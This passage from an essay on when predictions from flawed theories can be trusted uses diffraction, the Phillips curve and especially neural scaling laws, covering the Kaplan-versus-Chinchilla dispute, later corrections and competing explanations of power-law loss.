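| 100 | 151 | at most 153 | 0.97 |

The last two rows matter most here, because claiming that an error makes no difference means claiming that its effect is small. An average of 151 is not clear evidence of overheating, but it is also poor evidence that the water is no warmer than 150. It does support the claim that the mean temperature is at most 153. Similarly, a test that finds no effect from a false assumption only sets a limit on how large the effect could be, and a crude test sets a loose limit. These figures also rest on assumptions, in particular that the readings are independent and that their scatter is known.

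The Phillips curve's good fit in the 1950s and 1960s was a very weak test of the claim that the curve would survive a lasting rise in inflation. On Lucas's account, the data would have looked the same if the claim were false.

### Doing this without the true theory

Brooker could show that Kirchhoff's error was harmless because he could calculate the real wave from Maxwell's equations. Stanford's objection to the first view could also be raised here, since people seem able to prove the error harmless only when they no longer need the false theory. Physicists used Kirchhoff's formula for decades before computers made it practical to solve Maxwell's equations for such openings.

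However, one way to check without the true theory is to vary the suspect assumption. Kirchhoff could have added ripples of different lengths to his flat wave and worked out the resulting patterns. He would have found that in a wide opening, fine ripples barely change the pattern but coarse ones change it a lot. He would still have needed a reason to think that the screen produces only fine ripples, but that is easier to determine than the exact wave.

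Another is to derive the prediction from rival assumptions. Two theories named after Lord Rayleigh and Sommerfeld avoid Kirchhoff's contradiction by setting only U, or only ∂U/∂n, to zero behind the screen. For light that arrives straight on, and at a distance from the opening, the three formulas differ only in a factor that depends on the angle β:

| Assumed to be zero behind the screen | Factor | At 10° | At 60° |
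|---|---|---|---|
| U only | cos β | 0.985 | 0.5 |
| ∂U/∂n only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both (Kirchhoff) | (1 + cos β) / 2 | 0.992 | 0.75 |

A physicist can tell from the formulas alone that it hardly matters which assumption is right near the centre of the pattern, but that it matters a great deal at 60 degrees. But rival theories can share a mistake. Both of these still rely partly on the undisturbed wave in the opening, so their agreement can't show that Kirchhoff's first assumption is right. In 1966 E. W. Marchand and Emil Wolf derived exactly Kirchhoff's formula from a wave that the edges of the opening do disturb, which is much better evidence that the formula doesn't depend on the false assumption.

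Researchers can also test a theory near the edge of its range, where it should fail first. Microwaves are centimetres long, so an experimenter can easily make an opening only a few wavelengths wide, then narrow it and see how quickly the errors grow. The equivalent test for the Phillips curve was to look at countries where prices were already unstable. Lucas compared 18 countries in 1973 and found that the trade-off almost disappeared in Argentina and Paraguay, where demand was by far the most erratic. Two countries are not much evidence, but a government could have made the comparison before trying the policy at home.

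These checks cover only errors that somebody has thought of. Farr could have tried many different rates at which miasma thinned with height without learning anything about the role of water pipes in spreading cholera.

### How far to rely on the prediction

On this view, we first decide how much error we can tolerate in the prediction. We then vary the false part of the theory in every way the evidence still allows and see how much the prediction changes. If it changes by less than the tolerable error, we can rely on it. If it changes by more, or nobody can tell, we need a test that the prediction would probably fail if it were wrong. If we plan to act on the prediction, we also have to ask whether the action will disturb whatever has kept the relation it depends on stable.

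The official of 1866 can apply this view by comparing the miasma theory with the theory that dirty water spreads cholera. Both predict the greatest risk in London's low districts, so the official can send doctors there. Their predictions differ for any district whose water company has changed its source, so there the official should find out about the water first. An official in Newcastle in the summer of 1853 could have made the same comparison, because Snow had published his theory four years earlier. That official would have had reason to worry about water from the Tyne without first deciding whether Snow was right.

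## Does a law fitted to small models hold for larger ones?

The four views disagree first about extrapolation. Someone who trusts a good record may extend a formula that has fitted well, while someone who holds the fourth view wants to know what could change beyond the range where it was fitted. Scaling laws are a good test of this because researchers use them to plan training runs they can usually afford only once.

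### The advice of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They varied the number of parameters N, the compute C, and the data D, which they counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). When nothing else held the model back, the loss followed a power law in each:

L ∝ N^(−0.076),  L ∝ D^(−0.095),  L ∝ C^(−0.050)

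The trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so anyone with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, which leaves C^0.27 for data. Under that rule, someone with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Over the next two years, OpenAI built GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and DeepMind built Gopher with 280 billion, and both companies trained on about 300 billion tokens.

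As with Fermi's theory of beta decay, the equations implied that they had to fail somewhere. If data grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, then under the data law the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but the compute law has it falling as C^(−0.05). Eventually the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, trained later that year, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and Gopher took about 6 × 10²³.

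### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at every level of compute. They also fixed nine budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

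L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the penalties for having a limited model and limited data. For Gopher, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511 ≈ 1.993

Lack of data costs Gopher nearly five times as much as lack of parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs roughly the same compute, and for that one the formula gives

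1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

The split between model size and data is best when a 1 per cent change in either affects the loss equally, or αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since D is C/(6N), the best size then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which Hoffmann and colleagues reported as C^0.46. Their other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49, so size and data should grow at about the same rate.

The law of 2020 ranks the same two models the other way round. Its formula for size and data together is

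L = [(8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³/D]^0.095

which gives about 1.71 for Gopher's dimensions and 1.74 for the smaller model's. (The two laws come from different texts, so only the ranking within each is meaningful.) Training the smaller model was therefore a test that one of them had to fail.

DeepMind trained it and called it Chinchilla. It did better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of its weights. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison at a smaller scale. They trained a model of the size each law predicted would be best for 10²¹ operations, using the same settings for both, and the smaller model again did better.

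The two laws agree at about a billion parameters, which is within the range that the 2020 study covered, and then move apart:

| Compute (operations) | Best size, 2020 law | Best size, 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 10²¹ | 4.7 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 5.8 × 10²³ (Gopher) | 485 billion | 67 billion |

### What had gone wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and the run does best if the rate reaches its minimum near the end. The 2020 study had used one long schedule, of about 130 billion tokens, for every model. Early in such a run, the loss is higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached. This makes training on little data look less effective than it is, which they argued had helped to push the exponent for model size too high. They also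 noted that most of the earlier models were very small.

The explanation was reasonable, but they hadn't tested whether the schedule changed the exponent. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did. They rebuilt the 2020 set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. The exponent they began with is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had before they adjusted for batch size, the amount of data used for each update of the parameters. These are the results on one of two datasets:

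| Set-up | Exponent for best size | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The 2020 study's compute calculations left out the last layer of each language model, which turns the model's internal activity into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This omitted roughly 10 per cent of the compute for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. The warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, was also too long for small models, which reached their optimal number of training tokens before it ended. Because the study used large batches, small models also got only a few hundred updates.

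All three faults affected small models most, so they changed the line's slope, not just its height. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.497 without any decay. Hoffmann and colleagues were right that decay matters, because it lowers the loss, but it doesn't explain most of the difference between the two laws.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. The 2020 study had also left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers for the network to work on. They estimated the total as

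N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. At about 10 million parameters the embeddings make up half the model, but in a very large one they are negligible. Pearce and Song put this into the 2022 formula, generated artificial training curves for the sizes used in 2020, and fitted a power law to them. The exponent came out at 0.74 to 0.78, depending on which constants they used. The true relation in these units is a curve, and the 0.73 of 2020 is roughly its slope over the sizes that the earlier study had tested. They attribute more of the gap to counting than Porian and colleagues do, partly because they started from the adjusted exponent of 0.73 and didn't examine the warm-up.

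The faulty set-up had an R² of 0.999, meaning that the fitted line accounted for 99.9% of the variation, so a closer look at the fit would not have exposed the problem. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings because doing so gave cleaner trends.

The faults in the 2020 study did far less harm to its forecasts of loss from compute than to its predictions of the best model size. Porian and colleagues found that the poor training of small models made the loss look too high for a given amount of compute, while the missing layer made the compute look too low. These two errors nearly cancelled, so the curve of best loss against compute hardly moved when they corrected everything.

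Like the lens makers' belief about the eye, the mistaken diagnosis of 2022 inspired a better experiment, but the new exponent didn't depend on it. It did increase the compute needed, since giving each run its own schedule roughly doubled the total for Porian and colleagues. The mistake has also persisted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes the old error to runs that stopped short of convergence, although the models behind the 2022 law stopped short too.

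### Errors in the corrected law

The formula of 2022 had faults of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. Their refit gives

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They traced the difference to two mistakes. The 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data penalty about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the original authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper gave such a narrow interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

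Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02. At Chinchilla's scale, the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but the refit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods. DeepMind had used 20, which was a sound decision because it hadn't relied on the formula alone.

| Model | Loss, published constants | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|
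| Gopher | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Imaginary model with 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens | 1.746 | 1.844 |

The two versions predict almost the same loss for Gopher, and both predict a lower loss for Chinchilla. But the refit cuts Chinchilla's predicted advantage from 0.057 to 0.026, and the two predictions for the imaginary model differ by about 0.1, mostly because the versions have different estimates of the irreducible loss. Small runs don't measure the irreducible loss well, and it makes up more of the total as the other terms shrink.

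### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted

L = aC^b + c

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, and without using any results from it, they predicted its final loss on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate.

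This was a novel prediction that extrapolated very far. It was also a single success that OpenAI reported about itself, and outsiders can't tell how many other forecasts it made. To make the extrapolation more reliable, OpenAI trained the small models by the same methods as the large one, and had designed those methods to behave predictably at different scales. The success supports extrapolating when training methods are deliberately kept stable, but it is weak evidence about what happens when they change.

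Extrapolation also depends on the constant c, the irreducible loss. Suppose the true loss is 1.7 + C^(−0.154), where C is compute as a multiple of today's, so the loss today is 2.7. Near this point the loss falls at the same rate as a pure power law with an exponent of 0.057, and a researcher with a narrow range of data could easily mistake one for the other. With 1,000 times the compute, the true loss is 2.05, but the pure power law gives 1.82. With a million times the compute, the power law gives 1.23, which is below the irreducible 1.7. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all the studies without an irreducible term report about 0.05. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving the term out can easily make an exponent less than half what it should be.

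### How far forecasts now reach

In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers fitted a law to particle-collision models trained with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute. The law predicted all five losses to within 1 per cent. That accuracy is impressive, although these are not language models, and it may still not be enough to choose between two designs. For a language model with a loss of about 2, 1 per cent is 0.02, which is most of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla in the refit.

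Forecasts of other quantities may not extend as far. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of the rate at which models solve problems were useful over about two orders of magnitude of compute but unreliable beyond that.

A formula's accuracy also depends on which pilot runs it is fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) compares the 2022 formula with a rival that links the effects of model size and data. When both were fitted to a full grid of runs, they made similar errors on the most distant models. When they were fitted to only a sparse, L-shaped part of the grid, the 2022 formula's error grew about fourfold, to about six times its rival's. A team that saves money by testing only a few combinations of size and data may therefore lose much of the formula's accuracy.

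Tuning matters most for small models. Porian and colleagues found that the curve of best loss extrapolated well only when they tuned the optimiser for each model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws appear even in models of a few million parameters, but it still advises extrapolating them with care.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that even when a fit is sound, the effect of an uncertain exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. With the refit's standard error of about 0.02, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the estimate of the best model size uncertain by about 15 per cent. The 2020 exponent was too high by about 0.23, which makes the estimate wrong by a factor of five over the same distance. The standard error did not reveal that mistake because it measures only scatter around the assumed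 law.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, recommends holding back the larger runs, fitting the law to the rest, and checking whether the errors show a pattern. For example, if the law predicts slightly too low a loss at each successive size, its error will probably be larger at the next. This check would catch a gradual bend that begins within the range of the runs.

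### Breaks that leave no trace

Some bends are too sudden to catch this way. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope. With one break, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here x is the quantity being scaled up, such as compute, and y is the loss or some other measure of performance. The difference y − a falls as a power law in x, with exponent c₀ well before the break at x = d and c₀ + c₁ well after it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is.

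Suppose c₁ is 0.1 and the largest pilot run is at half of d. If f is 1, the coming break has already lowered the reducible loss by about 4 per cent, which careful researchers could detect. If f is 0.05, (x/d)^(1/f) is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, and the break has changed the reducible loss by about five parts in a billion, which is less than the variation between repeated training runs. Laws with and without the break then fit all the earlier points equally well, so no fitting method can predict a sharp break from the points before it.

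Caballero and colleagues found that their formula extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 69 per cent of the image tasks and 75 per cent of the language tasks they tested. They point out that, with enough breaks, it can fit any smooth curve. This creates the same risk of overfitting as the six-parameter curve through six points. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that a simple power law extrapolated somewhat more reliably than this formula for the accuracy of language models on standard tests.

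### What each view makes of it

Someone who trusts only the working parts of a theory can now identify those parts quite well. The forecast of loss from compute still holds after the corrections, but the advice on model size doesn't. This was much harder to see in 2020, although the test for idle assumptions would have helped. Counting all the parameters would have changed the exponent and shown that the advice depended on how people counted them.

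Someone who judges predictions by their track record would have assessed these two separately. In 2020 the advice on model size had no track record above 1.5 billion parameters, so it was a guess that called for a small test. The comparison at 10²¹ operations was such a test. Its two runs together took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train Gopher, and running them required no knowledge of warm-ups or last layers.

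On Lakatos's view, the episode was a success for the scaling programme. Its supporters kept the core claim that loss falls predictably with scale, changed the advice about model size and data, and predicted that a model a quarter the size of Gopher would outperform it. But the programme had also looked successful in 2020, when its advice on model size was wrong.

Someone holding the fourth view would have recommended varying the doubtful choices and checking whether the result changed, as Porian and colleagues did. Each of their simpler experiments took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a two-thousandth of what GPT-3 needed, so OpenAI could have run one before training GPT-3 and found that the exponent could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. However, the researchers would first have had to suspect the warm-up and the last layer, and in 2022 the experts at DeepMind suspected something else.

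The GPT-4 forecast doesn't help us choose between the views, because the recipe was stable and the fit was good, so every view allows us to trust it. A better test would use many forecasts that researchers register before training a large model. For each, they would record how accurate the law had been so far, whether the programme's latest changes had predicted anything new, whether the derivation used an assumption already known to be false, and how much the forecast changed when they varied the doubtful choices. If a law's past accuracy best predicted the size of its next error, that would favour judging a law by its record. If large errors came mainly from forecasts that had changed a lot when the choices were varied, even among laws with excellent records, that would favour the fourth view.

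## Does it matter which explanation of the scaling law is true?

Theorists have offered several explanations of why loss follows a power law. The explanations describe quite different processes, but each leads to a power law, so we can't tell which one is right from how well the laws fit.

### Many processes produce power laws

Power laws appear in the sizes of cities, earthquakes and fortunes. Newman (2011), in *Complex Systems*, reports that most researchers now think several mechanisms produce them and that there is probably no unified theory. Some had once hoped to find a single mechanism behind all of them.

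Two models of forest fires show why the explanation matters. In one, trees grow at random and lightning burns whatever patch it strikes, and the forest settles by itself into a state with fires of every size. In the other, a planner lays out firebreaks to lose as few trees as possible, given where sparks usually land. Both models give a power law for fire sizes. But if sparks began landing in new places, the planned forest could suffer enormous fires, while the unplanned one would burn much as before. Someone with only the record of past fires couldn't tell which to expect.

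An explanation of the scaling laws therefore needs evidence beyond the power law itself, such as a correct prediction of the exponent.

### The dimension of the data

A photograph may have a million pixels, but if the only things that change between photographs are the angle of a face and the brightness of the light, the pictures vary in just two independent ways. Their intrinsic dimension is 2. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that this number sets the exponent for model size:

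1. Suppose the data has dimension d and fills a cube with sides of length 1. A network with N parameters divides the cube into about N small cubes, each with sides of length s = N^(−1/d).
2. Within each small cube, the network approximates the right answer with a straight-line formula. For a smooth function, the error of such a formula is proportional to s².
3. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so

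L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

The 2020 scaling law for language has an exponent of 0.076, which gives d = 4/0.076, or about 53.

Testing this requires measuring d separately. Sharma and Kaplan measured it from the activity inside trained networks by comparing each data point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the next nearest, r₂. In d dimensions, the fraction of points for which r₂/r₁ is less than μ is 1 − μ^(−d).

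The theory did well on artificial data. When small networks learned to imitate a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs, 4/α came out close to the measured dimension, where α is the exponent for size. A harder test used the sum of the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher. The combined data had about eight dimensions, but the theory correctly predicted that only the larger part would set the exponent, because a network could learn the two parts separately.

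The result for language was much worse. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. This would give an exponent of at most 0.044, so halving the loss would take about 6 million times as many parameters instead of about 9,000 times as many. They point out that their argument strictly gives only a minimum for the exponent, since data with a simple structure may be easier to learn. The result is consistent with that minimum, but a measured dimension of 200 would have been too. The measurement also depends on small differences in the ratio r₂/r₁, which is below 1.013 for half the points at 53 dimensions and below 1.008 for half the points at 90.

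Later work makes the dimension of language look even less certain. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives an exponent of 2/d instead of 4/d. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also uses 2/d and infers a dimension of about 5.7 from the 2022 scaling law. The same formula gives 26 for the 2020 law. The paper attributes the difference to under-trained models in 2020, although omitting the irreducible loss also makes an exponent too small. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of about 7 within a single passage of text. With so many inferred and measured values, it would not be surprising if two agreed by chance.

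### When data or parameters are plentiful

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended this account to the amount of data and argued that it covers only some cases. If a network has far more parameters than its data requires, or far more data than its parameters can use, they call the scaling variance-limited. Suppose that someone trains ever wider networks on the same hundred images. The networks' predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network, and the random variation around that limit has a variance proportional to 1/width. The loss therefore approaches its own limit as

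L(width) − L(infinite width) ∝ 1/width

The exponent should be 1 whatever the images show. The same holds for a small network trained on more and more data. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 in both situations, across several types of networks and image datasets.

Bahri and colleagues call the other case resolution-limited. Either data or network size is effectively unlimited, and increasing the other lets the network divide the data more finely, as in Sharma and Kaplan's argument. The exponents for data and for size should be about equal, and both should depend on the data's dimension, d. In experiments with teacher networks, the exponents again matched 4/d, but for ordinary image datasets Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship as "less clear".

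They also changed the task and the images separately. Merging the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader ones left the exponent for data unchanged, while adding random noise to the images changed it considerably. This fits the idea that the exponent depends on how the images vary, since noise makes them vary in new ways and merging categories leaves them the same.

### Skills in order of frequency

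Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. In their model, a network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first.

Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed in a fraction of cases proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that lacking a skill costs the same amount each time. A network that has learned the first n skills then loses only on the rest, so its reducible loss is proportional to the tail of the distribution:

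∫ from n to ∞ of k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α) / α

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). Suppose also that a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. In D examples, the n-th skill appears about D × n^(−(α+1)) times, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The theory thus predicts the exponent for data from the exponent for size.

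Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset to these specifications, with 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks solved each puzzle rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the total loss fell smoothly because it averaged over hundreds of sudden improvements. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language is like the puzzles.

For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, and measured an exponent for size of 0.083. If the theory is right, the frequency of the k-th most common skill should then fall as k^(−1.083). They sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's successful predictions into groups that seemed to use the same parts of the network, and the group sizes fell roughly as k^(−1.24), with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. That is compatible with the theory, but it would also have been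 compatible with any exponent for size between about 0.04 and 0.44, which includes both the 2020 and 2022 values. They also found that the loss on most words improves gradually as models grow. This fits the theory if most words need many skills, but they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

The predicted link between the two exponents is a sharper test, and the fitted language laws allow a rough version of it:

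| Law | Exponent for size | Predicted exponent for data | Fitted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| 2022, published constants | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2022, refit | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

The prediction is too low each time, and it is closest to the constants that contained a fitting mistake. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with published results and likewise finds that it predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, which gives equal exponents for size and training steps. This is closer to the published results, so the problem may lie in the assumption about how long each skill takes to learn rather than in the idea of separate skills. If skill frequencies fall as 1/k, as word frequencies roughly do, both models also imply that larger networks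 don't improve at all.

Scaling laws don't seem to require either low-dimensional data or skills with power-law frequencies. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds them in networks trained on random walks, which are sequences made by moving randomly between connected points of a graph. These sequences have no obvious intrinsic dimension, and according to Cagnetta and colleagues, whose own theory is discussed below, the scaling laws appear even when the data contains no power laws.

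### Too many features for the space

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute the loss to overlap between features. If features are directions, a network of width m can fit only m of them at right angles, but a language model a few thousand units wide has to represent more than 50,000 tokens. The directions therefore overlap, and activating one feature produces a weak false signal for others.

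The average size of this interference follows from geometry. Take two arrows of length 1 pointing in random directions in m dimensions. The squares of an arrow's m components add up to 1, so each is 1/m on average, and the squared overlap between the two arrows is also 1/m on average. If the loss is proportional to the squared interference, then

L ∝ 1/m

The frequencies of the features hardly matter in this case. Liu and colleagues trained a simple model with 10,240 features and varied how crowded its representations were. With strong crowding, the exponent for width stayed near 1 for several quite different frequency distributions. With weak crowding, the model represented only the most common features, so the loss was a sum over the tail of ignored features, as in Michaud's theory. The loss then followed a power law only if the frequencies did.

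They next examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, and the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 by multiplying the exponent for size, about 0.35, by 2.52, because the number of parameters in those models grows as m^2.52.

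These values are reasonably close to 1, and the theory has no adjustable exponent. But Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model that also predicts 1/width scaling, in which units do the same job with independent errors. They think that model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. The overlaps are also weak evidence, since randomly chosen directions would show the same pattern. Training language models of equal width with different amounts of crowding would be a more convincing test, but Liu and colleagues varied crowding at fixed width only in the simple model.

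Crowding also can't be the whole explanation, because a network has to process its representations as well as store them. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that a language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its number of layers, probably because many layers do similar work and their errors average out.

### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for data from two measurements of the text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, which they find falls as n^(−β) for tokens n apart. The second is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more context. The best possible loss given n earlier tokens exceeds its long-context limit by an amount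 proportional to n^(−γ).

A model can learn to use a link only if the link stands out from chance. In P tokens of training text, chance produces apparent links of a size proportional to P^(−1/2), so the longest usable distance is where n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), or n = P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, then

L(P) − L(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent for data |
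|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much text and reduces the reducible loss by about a fifth.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should become a single curve when both axes are rescaled using β and γ, and they mostly did.

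Of the theories here, this one has passed the hardest test on language, because the measurements could easily have given the wrong exponent. The measurements were not wholly independent of the models, since the estimate of γ came from the performance of trained networks at predicting text with different amounts of context, but networks of different designs gave consistent values. The two predicted exponents are too close together, given their uncertainties, to show convincingly that the theory accounts for differences between texts. The models also used only a few tens of tokens of context, while commercial models use many thousands.

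The theory also gives a reason to expect the scaling law to change. In WikiText, the links weaken at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond that. The exponent should therefore change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts, even if every earlier run fell exactly on a straight line.

### When a wrong explanation does no harm

A company that trains a larger model of the same design, on more of the same kind of text, doesn't need to choose between these theories. All of them allow the measured curve to continue for a while, and none predicts the exponent as accurately as pilot runs can measure it. The company's forecast will be the same even if it believes the cause is intrinsic dimension and the true cause is crowding. Similarly, the choice among the three diffraction formulas makes little difference near the centre of the pattern, where they nearly agree.

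The explanation starts to matter when the company changes something. The table gives rough predictions for three changes, assuming the current exponent for size is 0.34. "Size-related loss" is the part of the loss that more parameters would remove.

| Theory | Same documents, but rare skills appear more often | Four times the width, same depth | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Exponent for size stays at 0.34 | Size-related loss falls to 39% | About 0.34 |
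| Skills by frequency | Exponent for size changes, for example to 0.2 | Size-related loss falls to 39% | 0.25 |
| Crowded features | Exponent for width stays near 1 | The part due to width falls to 25%, the rest stays | No prediction |
| Statistics of the text | Exponent for data changes if β or γ does | No prediction | γ/(2β), measured from the text |

Changing the data mixture matters most if the skills theory is true. If the new mixture made the frequency of the kth most common skill fall as k^(−1.2) instead of k^(−1.34), ten times the parameters would leave 63 per cent of the reducible loss instead of 46 per cent. A company that believed the intrinsic-dimension theory would see no reason to repeat its pilot runs, because the documents would still vary in the same ways.

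The crowding theory and the first two predict different results when a network is made wider without adding layers. Quadrupling the width multiplies the parameters by about 16, so theories that count only parameters predict a large improvement. But if width and depth each cause half the size-related loss, quadrupling the width leaves 62.5 per cent of it, and no amount of width can remove more than half. Liu and colleagues note that models above 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth, so we may learn little about them from the 1/width law.

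When data is scarce, the choice of theory affects how a company should divide its compute. On the intrinsic-dimension theory, the exponents for size and data are about equal, so the best model size grows as C^0.5, where C is compute. On the skills theory, it grows as C^(1/(2+α)), or about C^0.43. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be about 32 times as large on the first theory and about 19 times as large on the second. The measured exponent is close to 0.5, which counts against the original skills theory. A company should use the measured exponent, and would need a theory only for a kind of data on which it hadn't yet measured one.

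### An experiment that could decide

The best test would change one suspected cause while holding the others fixed. Researchers could extend Michaud's puzzles so that the frequency of each puzzle and the dimension of its inputs can be set separately. They would publish every theory's predicted exponents, then train networks of several widths and depths on each version, with several amounts of data. If the exponent for size changed with the frequencies but not with the dimension, that would favour the skills theory. The opposite result would favour intrinsic dimension. If the exponent for width stayed near 1 in every version, but came to depend on the frequencies once crowding was reduced, that would favour crowding.

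They would then have to repeat the test on real text, where nobody can yet list the skills or measure a large dimension reliably. A practical substitute is to vary the proportions of different kinds of document and measure β and γ for each mixture before training. Cagnetta's theory then predicts a specific exponent for each mixture. The mixtures should be different enough that the predicted exponents differ by much more than their uncertainties.

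More than one theory may be right. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a single model with two regimes, where separate skills set the exponent in one and the dimension sets it in the other. The researchers should therefore run the test at several scales, because the main cause may differ between small and large networks.

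## Can a theory's advice be sound when its assumptions fail? The case of learning rates for wide networks

Engineers who plan a large training run also have to choose its learning rate, and the best rate for a narrow network may not suit a wide one. Trying twenty values on the wide network would mean training it twenty times.

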